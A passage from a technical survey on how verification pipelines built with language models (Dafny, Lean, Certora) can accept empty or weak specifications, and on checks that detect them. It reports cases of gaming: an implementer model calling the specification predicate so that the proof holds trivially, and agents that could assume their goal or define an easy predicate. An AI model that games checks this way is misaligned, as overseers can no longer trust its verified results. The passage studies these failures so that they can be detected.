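| After "payroll" | ["handbook", "payroll"] | [] |
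| Does the safety rule hold? | No, "payroll" is not approved | Yes |

Without the barrier, the list starts empty and no step adds to it, so its length is always 0. The rule then applies to every i that is at least 0 and less than 0. No such i exists, so the rule is true whatever the agent reads, even if the approved list is empty.

This kind of vacuity is hard to notice by reading the safety predicate alone. Unlike "m equals m", which is visibly empty, the rule about tool calls is sensible, and many states would break it. It is vacuous only because this formal model never reaches any of those states, so a reviewer has to compare the rule with the permitted steps to find the problem. The comments would have helped here, since the language model had noted that the flow had no such list to check.

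The gates missed it because they test the proof as a whole. Gutting the file removes the entire invariant, including the clauses about the step count and the history. The proof needs those clauses, so the gutted version failed and the gate recorded a pass. The faulty variant failed as well. Neither result depended on the rule about tool calls, which needed no support from the proof.

Moon and Varshney propose an additional check that every safety rule applies to something in at least one reachable state. For the rule above, this means finding a state that satisfies

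|tool_calls| > 0

The specification written without the barrier would fail this check, and the one written with it would pass if at least one document is approved. However, the check would also flag rules that a flow doesn't need, so somebody would have to decide which empty rules matter. For example, the rule about file paths is empty but harmless in the document-retrieving flow, which reads no ordinary files according to another comment in the unrestricted specification.

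The version written behind the barrier also has a weakness, because its field names no longer match what the fields hold. Its guarantee about documents holds only if whoever sets up the system puts document names in `allowed_tools`. A flow that both called tools and read documents would have to use one list for both, so approving a tool called "search" would also approve a document called "search". Moon and Varshney suggest generating a suitable template for each flow from its contract, still behind the barrier. If it had been given a field for documents, a language model with full access to the code might also have filled it in correctly.

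The evidence for the barrier itself is weak. Moon and Varshney designed the pipeline, ran it and judged the specifications. They ran each combination only once, and a repeat run without the barrier might have used the tool fields for documents too. The unrestricted step also had much more to read, which may have affected the result. Neither run without the barrier produced a specification that simply restates the code, which is the failure the barrier is meant to prevent.

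One counterexample is enough to show that the gates can pass a bad specification. A specification passed all three gates and Dafny accepted the proof, even though the rule meant to control the flow's main sensitive operation had no effect. The researchers did not test the gates on a set of specifications known to be bad, so we can't tell how often this would happen.

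## Keeping the specification and the code independent

PocketFlow's barrier keeps the source code away from the step that writes the property. But a specification and a program can still share a mistake, for example when both are based on the same wrong test.

| Route | How both sides get the same mistake | What closes it |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | The specification restates what the code does | Hide the code from the specification writer |
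| Tests | A wrong expected result shapes the specification | Hide the tests from the specification writer |
| Pre-digested facts | Both authors build on one faulty summary of the requirement | Have each author read the original text |
| Verifier messages | Repair bends the specification towards the code | Freeze the specification before coding starts |
| The other author's definitions | The code calls the predicate that should judge it | Forbid such calls |
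| Model weights | One model misreads the same sentence twice | Use a different model or a person, which helps only partly |
| Ambiguous requirement | Both authors settle on the same wrong meaning | No separation does; somebody has to clarify the text |

Freezing the specification, as in ATLAS, stops the coding model from weakening it but also preserves any mistake already there. Bakšys and colleagues use the same tests to check the specification and to guide the coding model. A wrong expected output in those tests would push the specification and the code towards the same error, and the final test run would still pass.

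### Hiding the tests

*SpecGuard* treats a task's English description as authoritative and its tests as possibly wrong. It works in Lean and uses three agents. One reads the description and the codebase, with the tests hidden, and writes an executable specification. Another translates the tests into Lean without correcting them. The last writes a connector, which runs the specification on each test's scenario and compares the result with the one the test demands. If they differ, Lean can prove that no program f satisfies both:

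¬∃f: Spec(f) ∧ Test(f)

In one task, a function from the web framework Django should print years with four digits. The specification pads short years with zeros, so year 1 becomes "0001", but a corrupted test requires "001". Lean proves that the two conflict by computing the specification's output. If the specification writer had seen the test, it might have written a rule that produces "001", which would have removed the conflict.

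The developers corrupted the tests of 349 SWE-bench tasks and ran the tool with four models. For comparison, they had GPT-5.6 Sol read each task's description, code and tests and judge directly whether these conflicted, and they took the majority of five votes.

| Method | Conflicts found | Proved in Lean | Wrongly cleared | Inconclusive | False alarms on intact tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGuard, GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.0% | 51.1% | 8.1% | 34.9% | 6.0% |
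| SpecGuard, Claude Opus 5 | 70.5% | 47.0% | 4.3% | 25.2% | 3.4% |
| SpecGuard, Claude Fable 5 | 72.8% | 49.6% | 6.6% | 20.6% | 4.0% |
| SpecGuard, Kimi K3 | 58.5% | 47.9% | 8.6% | 33.0% | 12.0% |
| Direct judgement, GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.2% | None | 39.8% | 0% | 2.3% |

With the same model, direct judgement found slightly more conflicts than SpecGuard, but it wrongly cleared all the ones it missed. SpecGuard returned "inconclusive" for most of the ones it missed. This comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of hiding the tests, because the judge also wrote no specification. On 22 real conflicts from GitHub projects, SpecGuard with GPT-5.6 Sol found nine, proved eight of them, wrongly cleared one and was inconclusive on twelve.

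When different people write the specification and the code, they describe the same behaviour in different terms, and somebody has to match the two descriptions. SpecGuard's developers examined 99 of its wrong verdicts and traced 69% to the connector, 20% to the specification and 8% to the translated tests. They traced none to Lean's proof checking.

One auditor also read 60 of the successful Lean proofs and judged 52 faithful to the task, 2 weak and 6 spurious. In one task, the corrupted test required an error message, which the specification could not represent. The conflict was real, but the connector reported a mismatch without checking the test, so the proof would have succeeded whatever the test required.

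SpecGuard does not make the specification and the code fully independent. The specification writer can read the existing code, though it is instructed to take the intended behaviour from the description. All three agents in a run also use the same model.

### Two readings of the same clinical trial

Maji (2026), in *When Verification Is Not Agreement*, had two models read the same requirement separately and used Dafny to compare the results. The requirements were eligibility criteria for clinical trials, limited to those that compare a variable with a number, such as a minimum age. One model, the Specifier, turns the criteria into a Dafny predicate called `MatchSpec`. The other, the Implementer, writes a method that decides whether a patient is eligible. An invented example shows the arrangement:

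```dafny
predicate MatchSpec(age: int, bmi: real) {
  age > 18 && bmi < 30.0
}

method CheckEligibility(age: int, bmi: real) returns (eligible: bool)
  ensures eligible == MatchSpec(age, bmi)
{
  eligible := age >= 18 && bmi < 30.0;
}
```

The postcondition requires both to give the same answer for every patient. Dafny rejects this method because the two differ on an 18-year-old with a body-mass index (BMI) below 30. Maji found the same disagreement about age 18 in a real trial.

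In the first version of the experiment, both models received the same list of facts, already extracted from the text. Dafny accepted 50 of 52 documents on the first attempt. Maji then mutated the specifications, for example by shifting a threshold, and Dafny rejected every mutant.

These results provide almost no evidence about whether the models interpreted the criteria correctly. If the list contains `age >= 18`, both models copy it, and Dafny only has to prove that the condition equals itself. If the list wrongly contains `age < 18`, the proof is just as easy. The mutants don't help, because the postcondition requires the code to match the original predicate for every patient, and such code can't also match a mutant that gives some patient a different answer. Rejecting the mutants shows that the thresholds affect the result, but not that they are correct.

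Maji therefore had each model read the original text. It instructed the Specifier to read literally and the Implementer to read for the clinical intent. Both had to use variable names from a fixed list. The Implementer received the names and types of the Specifier's variables, but not its thresholds, and had one attempt. The table shows the results for 96 documents, excluding those for which a model produced unusable output.

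| Specifier | Implementer | Agreement | Contradiction | Coverage gap | Documents compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-mini | 59.3% | 26.4% | 14.3% | 91 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-4.1-mini | 53.0% | 19.3% | 27.7% | 83 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-nano | 14.3% | 24.2% | 61.5% | 91 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | GPT-5.4-mini | 34.4% | 42.7% | 22.9% | 96 |

A coverage gap occurs when one model leaves out a condition that the other includes, while a contradiction occurs when the two models set incompatible conditions on the same variable.

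Even when one model played both roles, its two readings differed on about four documents in ten. Some of this disagreement comes from the different reading instructions and some from chance. Average agreement barely changed over three runs, but individual documents often moved between categories. With the newest pair, only 51% of documents stayed in the same category all three times.

Agreement also fell as documents grew more complex. When one model filled both roles, agreement was 78.6% for documents with one to three conditions, 52.8% for those with four to seven and 15.4% for those with eight or more. Small differences add up across conditions, so two readings that match on 89% of individual conditions would fully match on 79% of documents with two conditions but only 50% of documents with six.

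The large drop when the two GPT-4.1 models swapped roles is hard to interpret, because they also swapped reading instructions. The design may also exaggerate the difference. The proof fails if a weak Implementer misses a criterion, but a weak Specifier missing one altogether can't make it fail, because the method's parameters come only from the Specifier's variables and the Implementer has no variable to express the criterion with.

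The newest pair of models mostly extracted the same variables but often disagreed about the conditions on them. They may have disagreed because they followed their different instructions more closely. Maji did not run a newer model in both roles, which would have helped test this.

One of the 13 agreements with GPT-4.1-nano as Implementer was not a second reading at all. The model wrote a comment that the text contained no numeric thresholds, followed by this line:

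```dafny
  eligible := MatchSpec(age, bmi);
```

The postcondition then only requires `MatchSpec` to equal itself. Excluding this case lowers agreement for the pair from 14.3% to 13.2%. Maji found the case by searching the method's body for the predicate's name, which would miss a call inside a helper function. Declaring the predicate `ghost` would be safer, since Dafny doesn't allow executable code to compute its results with ghost definitions.

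Maji's software can also show the Implementer a counterexample from Dafny and ask for a repair, but these experiments did not use that feature. Repair would probably increase agreement. But a counterexample with an 18-year-old patient reveals the Specifier's age cutoff, so the corrected method would no longer be an independent reading.

### What disagreement reveals without a correct answer

Maji had no reference answers. In one trial, the two readings were `age >= 18` and `age < 18`, which can't both be right. A reviewer can see from the disagreement which sentence to check, but not which reading is wrong.

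Disagreement also sets a minimum error rate. If every document has one correct reading, at least one model must be wrong whenever the two differ, so

average error rate of the two readings ≥ disagreement rate / 2

For GPT-4.1-mini in both roles, this gives a minimum of 20%, and for the newest pair, 33%. It gives no maximum, because two readings that agree may both be wrong. The minimum also assumes that the text has a single correct meaning. If a criterion is ambiguous, two readings can differ without either being clearly wrong.

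### Why separate authors make the same mistakes

Freezing specifications, hiding tests and reading separately all control what an author can see. But two authors who share only the requirement can still misread the same part of it, because some parts are harder to understand than others.

Suppose that 90% of requirements are easy and each author misreads them 1% of the time. The other 10% are hard, and each author misreads them half the time. Each author then misreads 5.9% of requirements overall. If their errors were independent, both would misread the same requirement 0.059² = 0.35% of the time. The actual figure is

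0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.5² = 2.5%

which is about seven times higher, even though the authors never communicated. In general, if θ is the chance that an author misreads a particular requirement,

P(both misread it) = mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

Whenever some requirements are harder than others, errors in the specification and the code coincide more often than independence predicts. If the two authors misread a requirement in different ways, a proof attempt may expose the problem. Misreading it in the same way is dangerous because the proof can succeed even though both the specification and the code are wrong.

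Engineers encountered this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program, all the versions run together, and the system uses the majority answer. This works best if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in 1986 in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven students at two universities, without contact with each other, each wrote their own version of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 tests before it was run on a million random inputs.

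*Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) reports that the program versions were individually very reliable, but two or more failed on the same input substantially more often than would be expected if they failed independently. Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independent failures at the 99% confidence level.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with five agent tools, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the 200 tests. Two or more of these 48 programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with an expected 115 if failures were independent.

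Many of the shared failures came from the same mistake in geometry. The programs had to determine whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle can contain them if they form a long, flat triangle. If the specification contained the same mistake, a verifier could accept all of those programs. Other failures occurred very close to a threshold, because the requirement was ambiguous about how to measure angles.

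### Would a different model or a person solve it?

Using a different model helps somewhat. In Ron and colleagues' experiment, 87 of 158 pairs of faulty programs from different agent tools (55%) failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 34 of 52 pairs from the same tool (65%). Taking a majority vote among three programs reduced average failures from 387 to 131 per million. However, one program with 10,469 failures accounts for more than half of the original average, so much of the improvement comes from outvoting it.

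*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 224 contest problems. It compared the reliability gained from a three-program vote with the gain expected if the programs failed independently. Programs from the same model achieved 27% of the expected gain, and programs from different models achieved 44%. Changing the prompt made little difference, which suggests that giving one model two roles with different instructions adds little independence. Programs also failed together more often on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, which are easy for a specification to get wrong too.

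Researchers disagree about whether stronger models make more independent errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models agreed more often in their errors, even when they came from different companies. Nogueira and colleagues, however, found that stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models. The two studies used different tasks and measures, and two models can fail the same test without giving the same wrong answer. Nogueira and colleagues also left out the largest models, so neither result settles how today's best models would behave as specification writers.

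If several models are available, their disagreements may be more useful than a majority vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, less than the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, including most of those the vote got wrong, so a person who checked the disagreements could have found the right answer to most of the questions the vote missed.

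Human authors may make more varied errors than models do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three companies' models, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. But forecasting is very different from writing specifications, and failures also coincided in Knight and Leveson's experiment, where the programmers were human. None of these experiments paired a human specification with a model's code, so they don't show how often a person and a model make the same mistake.

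A person who reviews a model's draft specification, as in Wesselink and colleagues' method, starts from the model's reading of the requirement and may adopt its mistakes. Writing the specification directly from the requirement avoids this, but the person can still misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way as the model. It is safer to ask whoever wrote the sentence what it means. A language model can also ask, if the pipeline allows it.

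## Detecting proofs that establish nothing

A specification can still be empty even when it is kept apart from the code. In PocketFlow's document-retrieving flow, the rule about approved tools passed all three of the pipeline's gates even though it had no effect. Other methods check for emptiness more directly, using only the specification and sometimes the code and proof, without tests or expected outputs.

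### Vacuity in model checking

The oldest of these checks come from model checking, in which a tool explores the reachable states of a formal model to decide whether a formula about its behaviour holds. The tool produces a counterexample if the formula fails, but most tools don't show the user why a formula holds.

The standard example is the rule "every request is eventually granted":

G(request → F grant)

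G means "at every moment" and F means "sooner or later". In a system that never receives requests, the formula holds whatever the system does about grants. A formula holds vacuously if it holds and some part of it could be replaced with anything without changing the result. In 1997 Beer and colleagues described a way to detect such cases for a limited class of formulas, and *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking* (2003) extended it to every part of a formula in a much richer logic.

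It isn't necessary to try every replacement. For a part ψ that occurs once in a formula φ, two are enough, by a theorem that Ankireddy, Paria and colleagues (2025), in *LASA*, restate. The part makes no difference in a system M exactly when

M satisfies φ[ψ ← true] if and only if M satisfies φ[ψ ← false]

Replacing "F grant" with true gives a formula that always holds. Replacing it with false gives G(request → false), which means that no request ever arrives. Both formulas hold in the system without requests, so "F grant" does not affect the result there. In a system that can receive a request, the second formula fails. The 2003 method can then produce an "interesting witness", a run that satisfies the original formula and contains a request.

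The same replacement exposes the empty rule in PocketFlow. Putting false in place of "tool_calls[i] ∈ allowed_tools" gives

∀i: 0 ≤ i < |tool_calls| ⟹ false

which holds only when the list is empty. In the formal model written without the barrier, the list is always empty, so the altered rule still holds and the check reports vacuity. In the model written behind the barrier, the list can grow, so the altered rule fails. Unlike PocketFlow's own vacuity gate, this check tests one part of the formula at a time.

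Ankireddy and colleagues use vacuity rules to filter security properties that language models write for computer chips, discarding the vacuous ones before they reach a hardware verifier. But *Vacuity in practice*, by Ben-David, Copty and colleagues, cites reports that users of model checkers do not regard every vacuity as a problem.

### Checking the specification by itself

These replacements test a formula against a particular system. *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* defines vacuity for specifications that have no system yet. A specification is inherently vacuous if replacing some part of it with the most demanding alternative leaves an equivalent specification. In one example, the first clause requires that a grant eventually follow whenever the system is busy, and the second requires the same whenever it is not busy. Together the clauses only require that grants keep coming, so whether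 the system is busy makes no difference.

Contradictions and always-true statements are the extreme cases, and a solver can look for both before anyone writes code. Applied to the faulty specifications of `Largest`, the queries are:

- Does any list satisfy |a| = 0 and |a| > 0? None does, so the precondition is contradictory.
- Does any m satisfy m ≠ m? None does, so the postcondition is always true.

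The weak specification and the one derived from the implementation pass both queries, because each allows some results and forbids others.

Certora, a company that makes a verifier for smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain), offers a similar tautology check. It tests a rule's assertion without the rule's preconditions and operations. In an example from Certora's *Checking Specifications*, a rule is meant to show that a transfer does not reduce the receiver's balance. The rule saves the balance before and after the transfer, but its assertion compares the balance saved after the transfer with a new reading of the current balance. These are always equal, so the assertion amounts to "m equals m" with longer names, which is easy to overlook.

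### Asking the verifier to prove false

Contradictory assumptions let a verifier prove anything, so an easy way to find them is to ask for a proof of something that is never true. In Dafny this takes one extra line:

```dafny
method Largest(a: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires |a| == 0 && |a| > 0
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < |a| ==> a[k] <= m
  ensures m in a
{
  assert false;
  m := 0;
  // the rest of the body as before
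}
```

Dafny now has to prove

|a| = 0 ∧ |a| > 0 ⟹ false

which is true, because no list satisfies the left side. Dafny accepts the line, and its success reveals the contradiction. For the specification "m equals m", the precondition is only |a| > 0. The list [5] satisfies that, so Dafny rejects `assert false`. The specification therefore passes this test, although it guarantees nothing about the result.

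Certora's verifier can run the test automatically on every rule. Certora's *Rule Sanity Checks* illustrates it with a rule that requires a number to be both greater than 2 and less than 1. In practice, contradictions tend to come from several conditions combined. In another example, a rule requires that address zero hold no tokens, but the contract's balance function always fails for address zero. No run gets past that line, so the verifier never tests the assertion at the end.

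An `assert false` can miss a contradiction if it is placed too early. In the Amazon paper *Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification*, Tomb and Joshi (2025) describe a function `Find` specified to return a position strictly between two given positions. A caller passes 0 and 1, which have no whole number between them. After the call, Dafny can prove that the list [42, 43] has 45 at the returned position. An `assert false` at the top of the caller would fail, as it should in sound code, so it would reveal the problem only if placed after the call, where it would pass.

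Smoke testing, the automated form of this test, therefore inserts the assertion in many places. It also flags unreachable code, even when the specification is not at fault. On one private codebase, Boogie's smoke testing gave 2,897 warnings, too many for Tomb and Joshi to classify.

The test also depends on the solver finding the contradiction. If a precondition requires positive integers with a³ + b³ = c³, the equation from the first section that Dafny cannot prove unsolvable, Dafny rejects `assert false` and the specification appears sound.

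Even consistent assumptions can undermine a proof. If an agent assumes the condition it was supposed to prove, `assert false` will usually fail to verify, just as it would in a valid proof, so the scans for disabled obligations described earlier are still necessary.

### Finding out what a proof relied on

Since version 4.4, Dafny has been able to report which parts of a program a proof used. When Z3 establishes that no values break a verification condition, it can return an unsatisfiable core, a subset of the formula's pieces that is enough to rule out all such values. The proof does not need the other pieces.

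To connect these pieces to the source code, Tomb and Joshi attach a true-or-false switch v to each statement. The rules for the weakest precondition become:

wp(assert P, Q) = (v ∧ P) ∧ Q

wp(assume P, Q) = (v ⟹ P) ⟹ Q

Dafny turns on every assumption's switch in Z3 and then checks which switches appear in the core. An assumption has no effect when its switch is off, so the switch appears only if the proof used the assumption. Assignments work the same way because the verifier turns `x := f` into an assumption that the new `x` equals `f`.

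A normal proof of an assertion always uses the assertion's switch, because the proof would fail with the switch off. If the switch is missing from the core, Dafny completed the proof without using the assertion itself. Either the assumptions contradict each other or no run reaches that point.

For the contradictory specification of `Largest`, Dafny warns that it proved the postconditions using contradictory assumptions. The warning catches the same fault as `assert false`, without the extra line. Dafny gives no such warning for the postcondition "m equals m", because the proof does use that postcondition, even though it is trivial.

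A different report, the "Unused by proof" list in Dafny's verification log, can catch "m equals m". If the loop's only invariant is that i stays between 0 and |a|, Dafny has to prove that the index stays in range and the loop ends, and neither depends on m. The log should therefore list `m := 0` and `m := a[i]` as unused. A programmer could assign any other integers there and the method would still verify.

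The three other invariants in the original body would hide this. Dafny uses the assignments to m to prove those invariants, so the assignments would count as used even though no postcondition depends on them. This is a limitation for machine-written code, since repair tends to leave surplus annotations. Removing these annotations first, as Faria and colleagues' minimising program does, would make the log more informative.

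Once surplus invariants are removed, the log can also expose some weak specifications. If the postcondition is "every element is at most m", the loop meets it from any starting value, so the log should list `m := 0` as unused, which happens to be the line with the mistake. If the postcondition is instead "m is the larger of 0 and the greatest element", the proof needs every assignment to m, and nothing suspicious appears in the log.

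Dafny can also warn about unnecessary preconditions. In Tomb and Joshi's example, a binary search requires a sorted list but has no postcondition. Dafny has to prove only that the indices stay in range, which doesn't depend on the order of the elements, so it reports the precondition as unnecessary. The warning is an indirect sign that the postcondition is missing.

In `Largest`, the same warning should appear for `requires |a| > 0` under every non-contradictory specification that the faulty code meets, because the code starts at 0 and so never needs the list to have an element, as it would if it started at `a[0]`. A careful reader might then wonder how the method can find the largest element of a list that may be empty. Many other errors, however, would not produce this hint.

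Boogie can also track the two sides of an implication P ⟹ Q separately. If a proof of the implication uses only P, then P is never true and Q is irrelevant, as in the request-and-grant problem.

Tomb and Joshi tried the method on four Dafny codebases with about 22,800 proof goals and got 707 warnings. Of these, 537 concerned assumptions or intermediate assertions that no proof needed. Another 17 came from `assume false`, and 31 came from deliberate proofs by contradiction, which programmers can label to silence the warning. The most serious finding was a contradiction in the background axioms that Dafny adds to every program. It caused 69 warnings, and Dafny's developers have since fixed it.

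Tracking raised the average solving time by 20% to 73%, depending on the codebase. A small number of difficult proofs caused most of the increase, so the median changed by only a few per cent. Tracking also made some proofs fail that normally succeed, and failures across the four codebases rose from 6 to 28.

An unsatisfiable core can include pieces that the proof did not need, and Dafny then misses a contradiction or an unused line. Dafny may also make the opposite error and report an assertion as unnecessary even though the proof fails without it. This can happen when the assertion helps the solver merely by mentioning an expression.

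### Replacing the goal in Lean

In Lean the agent writes the proof itself, and a check can run that proof again with a different conclusion. Mei and Douglas (2026), in *Beyond LLM Judge*, a paper on translating mathematics into Lean, replace the goal with VacQ, an opaque statement about which nothing is known. If the proof still compiles, it never depended on the goal. The following proof would fail this check:

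```lean
theorem claim (f : Nat → Nat) (x : Nat)
    (h1 : x > 2) (h2 : x < 1) : f x = 2 := by
  exfalso
  omega
```

The command `exfalso` changes the goal to proving a contradiction, and `omega` finds one in the two assumptions about x. The same two commands would prove VacQ, or that f x equals 17.

Mei and Douglas built the check after a case in their own project, which translates a reference library of mathematical functions. One entry concerns the Fresnel integral C(z), a function of complex numbers with infinitely many zeros in the first quadrant, where the real and imaginary parts are both positive. The library lists these zeros in order of increasing absolute value and gives approximate formulas for the later ones. The Lean version assumed that:

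- every number in the list is a zero in the first quadrant;
- the list contains every such zero;
- the real parts strictly increase along the list.

The third assumption is a mistranslation, because the library orders the zeros by absolute value and not by real part. It looks harmless, but no list can satisfy all three. According to the library, the imaginary part of the nth zero is approximately

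yₙ ≈ α / (2λ), where λ = √(4n − 1) and α = (2/π) ln(πλ)

As n grows, λ grows faster than its logarithm, so yₙ shrinks towards 0. If x + iy is a zero, so is its mirror image y + ix, so the real parts of the mirror images also shrink towards 0. The list has to contain these mirror images, and eventually one has a smaller real part than the first entry. This contradicts the third assumption, that the first entry has the smallest real part.

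The proof compiled, and the statement passed a model-based review for faithfulness, which included back-translation into English, the method that claimcheck uses. Of the methods Mei and Douglas tested, only the goal-replacement check flagged the statement. They built that check because of this case, so the result shows that the check can find a subtle contradiction but not how often it would find new ones.

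The vacuity checks had mixed results on three outside collections of statements. Of the 39 flags they raised, 13 were on statements already labelled incorrect, 5 led to newly confirmed defects and 21 were false alarms. Two of the collections came without proofs, so goal replacement could not run on them, and a simpler check looked only for statements that trivial proof methods could settle.

In a separate test, Mei and Douglas deliberately added impossible assumptions to 20 statements. The vacuity checks flagged none of them, presumably because the altered statements had no finished proofs to test. The back-translation review flagged all 20. So models may be good at noticing blatant contradictions, while the mechanical check is more useful for contradictions that take real mathematics to see.

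Even with a finished proof, goal replacement finds a contradiction in the assumptions only if the proof uses it. If the proof instead reaches the original goal by ordinary steps, those steps will not prove VacQ, and the statement passes the check even though its assumptions conflict.

### Requiring the postcondition to name the specification

Some pipelines put the specification in one file and the implementation in another. A method can then verify without referring to the specification it was supposed to meet. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in its own pipeline. In one example, the specification file defined a predicate for the correct answer, but the method's postcondition required only a result of at least 0, and its body returned 0.

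The earlier checks would probably find nothing wrong there. The assumptions are consistent, the postcondition is not always true, and the proof uses the assignment. Vempaty and colleagues therefore added what they call the ensures-binding gate. Suppose a method has postconditions E₁ to Eₙ. Preds(S) is the set of predicates and functions defined in the specification file S, including any supporting files it imports, and Ids(Eᵢ) is the set of names in the postcondition Eᵢ. The gate accepts the method exactly when

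n ≥ 1 ∧ ∃i, ∃p ∈ Preds(S): p ∈ Ids(Eᵢ)

The method must have at least one postcondition that refers to something from the specification file. Any others may be extra guarantees. The gate checks only the program's syntax and needs no solver, so it takes less than 10 milliseconds per component.

For `Largest`, a specification file might contain these definitions:

```dafny
predicate IsLargest(a: seq<int>, m: int) {
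  m in a && forall k :: 0 <= k < |a| ==> a[k] <= m
}
predicate Acceptable(a: seq<int>, m: int) { true }
```

The gate's verdict then depends on how the method states its postcondition.

| Postcondition | Gate's verdict | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| `IsLargest(a, m)` | Accepted | The largest element |
| The two full clauses, written out in the method | Rejected | The largest element |
| `m >= 0` | Rejected | Very little |
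| `Acceptable(a, m)` | Accepted | Nothing |
| `IsLargest(a, m) \|\| true` | Accepted | Nothing |

The gate rejects the two written-out clauses even though they mean the same as `IsLargest`. It accepts `Acceptable`, which is always true, because it checks the name and not the definition. Vempaty and colleagues acknowledge both kinds of error. In their internal audit, about 27% of the components that Dafny had accepted failed the gate, but because of these errors they do not treat that figure as a rate of vacuous proofs.

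The gate is most useful when someone other than the agent has written or reviewed the specification file and software has locked it. An agent that controls the file can define whatever predicate is easiest to prove. The solver query for always-true statements would catch `Acceptable`, but not a predicate that only requires m to be at least 0. The gate also doesn't check preconditions, so a method with a contradictory `requires` clause passes if its postcondition contains `IsLargest`.

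### Which checks catch which failures

The table compares how the checks perform on the faulty kinds of specification from `Largest` and on rules that never apply, such as PocketFlow's rule about tools. "Sometimes" means that the result depends on how the specification, code or proof is written.

| Check | Contradictory assumptions | Missing or always-true postcondition | Rule that never applies | Weak specification | Implementation-derived specification |
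|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing parts of a formula in model checking | Yes | Sometimes | Yes | No | No |
| Solver queries on the specification alone | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| `assert false` | Yes, if well placed | No | Only in unreachable code | No | No |
| Dafny's contradiction warning | Yes | No | Only in unreachable code | No | No |
| Dafny's list of unused code | Yes, but without the cause | Yes, if no surplus invariants hide it | Sometimes | Sometimes | No |
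| Goal replacement in Lean | Only if the proof exploits them | No | Sometimes | No | No |
| Ensures-binding gate | No | Yes, unless it names a predicate | No | Only if it names no predicate | Only if it names no predicate |

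## Testing whether a specification is strong enough

Most checks for empty proofs miss a weak specification such as "every element is at most m", but examples can expose it. A good specification accepts correct input-output pairs and rejects incorrect ones, so a tool can test it much as a programmer tests code. For the list [5, 3, 7], a specification of `Largest` should accept 7 and reject 8.

### Checking examples with the verifier

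The simplest way to test a postcondition is to run it on examples, but Dafny specifications often contain conditions that no program can run, such as a claim about all integers. Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, had Dafny prove things about the examples instead. His tool replaces the body of the method with one fixed input and one fixed output:

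```dafny
method Largest(a: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires |a| > 0
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < |a| ==> a[k] <= m
{
  assume {:axiom} a == [5, 3, 7];
  m := 7;
}
```

Dafny now has to prove that this output meets the postcondition for this input. For a postcondition φ, an input i and an output o, the Hoare triple is

{true} x := i; y := o {φ(x, y)}

Dafny accepts the 7, as it should. But it also accepts the method if the last line is `m := 8`, so the specification lets a wrong result through. It rejects `m := 0`, because 0 is smaller than 5. Lahiri turns such results into a score:

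completeness = wrong outputs rejected / wrong outputs tried

The tool tries up to five wrong outputs per test. It makes them by slightly changing the right answer, such as by adding a random number from 1 to 10 or dropping an element from a list. SpecRL's training reward, described earlier, contains the same kind of fraction.

Faria and colleagues' tests instead require Dafny to prove that the result must equal the expected one. A passing test rules out every wrong output at once, but a good specification will fail if the requirement allows several answers. Lahiri's check avoids this problem as long as none of the outputs it treats as wrong is acceptable.

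Lahiri applied the tool to the Dafny version of MBPP, whose creators had labelled 153 specifications by hand as wrong, weak or strong. The tool could process only 64 of them, partly because its parser was crude and partly because Dafny could not complete some proofs about recursive definitions. For most of the 64, the scores matched the labels.

Some disagreements revealed mistakes in the labels. One method should return the elements that two lists share. GPT-4's specification required every element of the result to be in both lists, with no duplicates. The reviewers had called it strong, but it scored 0.6. For [3, 4, 5, 6] and [5, 7, 4, 10], the right answer is [4, 5]. The specification rejects [6] but accepts [4], because it doesn't require the result to include every shared element. Another "strong" specification was meant to describe the largest difference between two elements of a list,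 but it required only that no difference exceed the result, which is the same weakness as in "every element is at most m".

In other cases the test was wrong. Someone copying the tests from Python had entered 25 instead of 125 as the cube of 5, so a correct specification failed.

The method has a logical gap because Dafny may fail to prove something true. Lahiri counts a failed proof as a rejection only if Dafny has already accepted the specification on all the right outputs. The two proofs differ in only one value, so he expects them to be about equally hard, which is plausible but not guaranteed.

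### Which clause is wrong, and in which direction

Lahiri's scores cover only the postcondition. *Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to preconditions and applies it to JML, a specification language for Java. Its tool gives four scores.

| Score | What it measures | Likely fault if it is low |
|---|---|---|
| PostCorr | Share of right outputs that the postcondition accepts | Wrong postcondition |
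| PostComp | Share of wrong outputs that the specification rejects | Weak postcondition |
| PreCorr | Share of valid inputs that the precondition accepts | Precondition too strong |
| PreComp | Share of invalid inputs that the precondition rejects | Precondition too weak |

An input counts as invalid if it makes a reference implementation fail, for instance by raising an exception. As in Lahiri's approach, the verifier checks each example on a stub, a version of the method whose body is replaced by fixed values.

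Spec-Harness closes the logical gap by running two proof attempts for each example. Let ψ be the precondition. To accept an output o for an input i, the verifier must prove

ψ(i) ⟹ φ(i, o)

and to reject it, the verifier must prove the opposite:

ψ(i) ∧ ¬φ(i, o)

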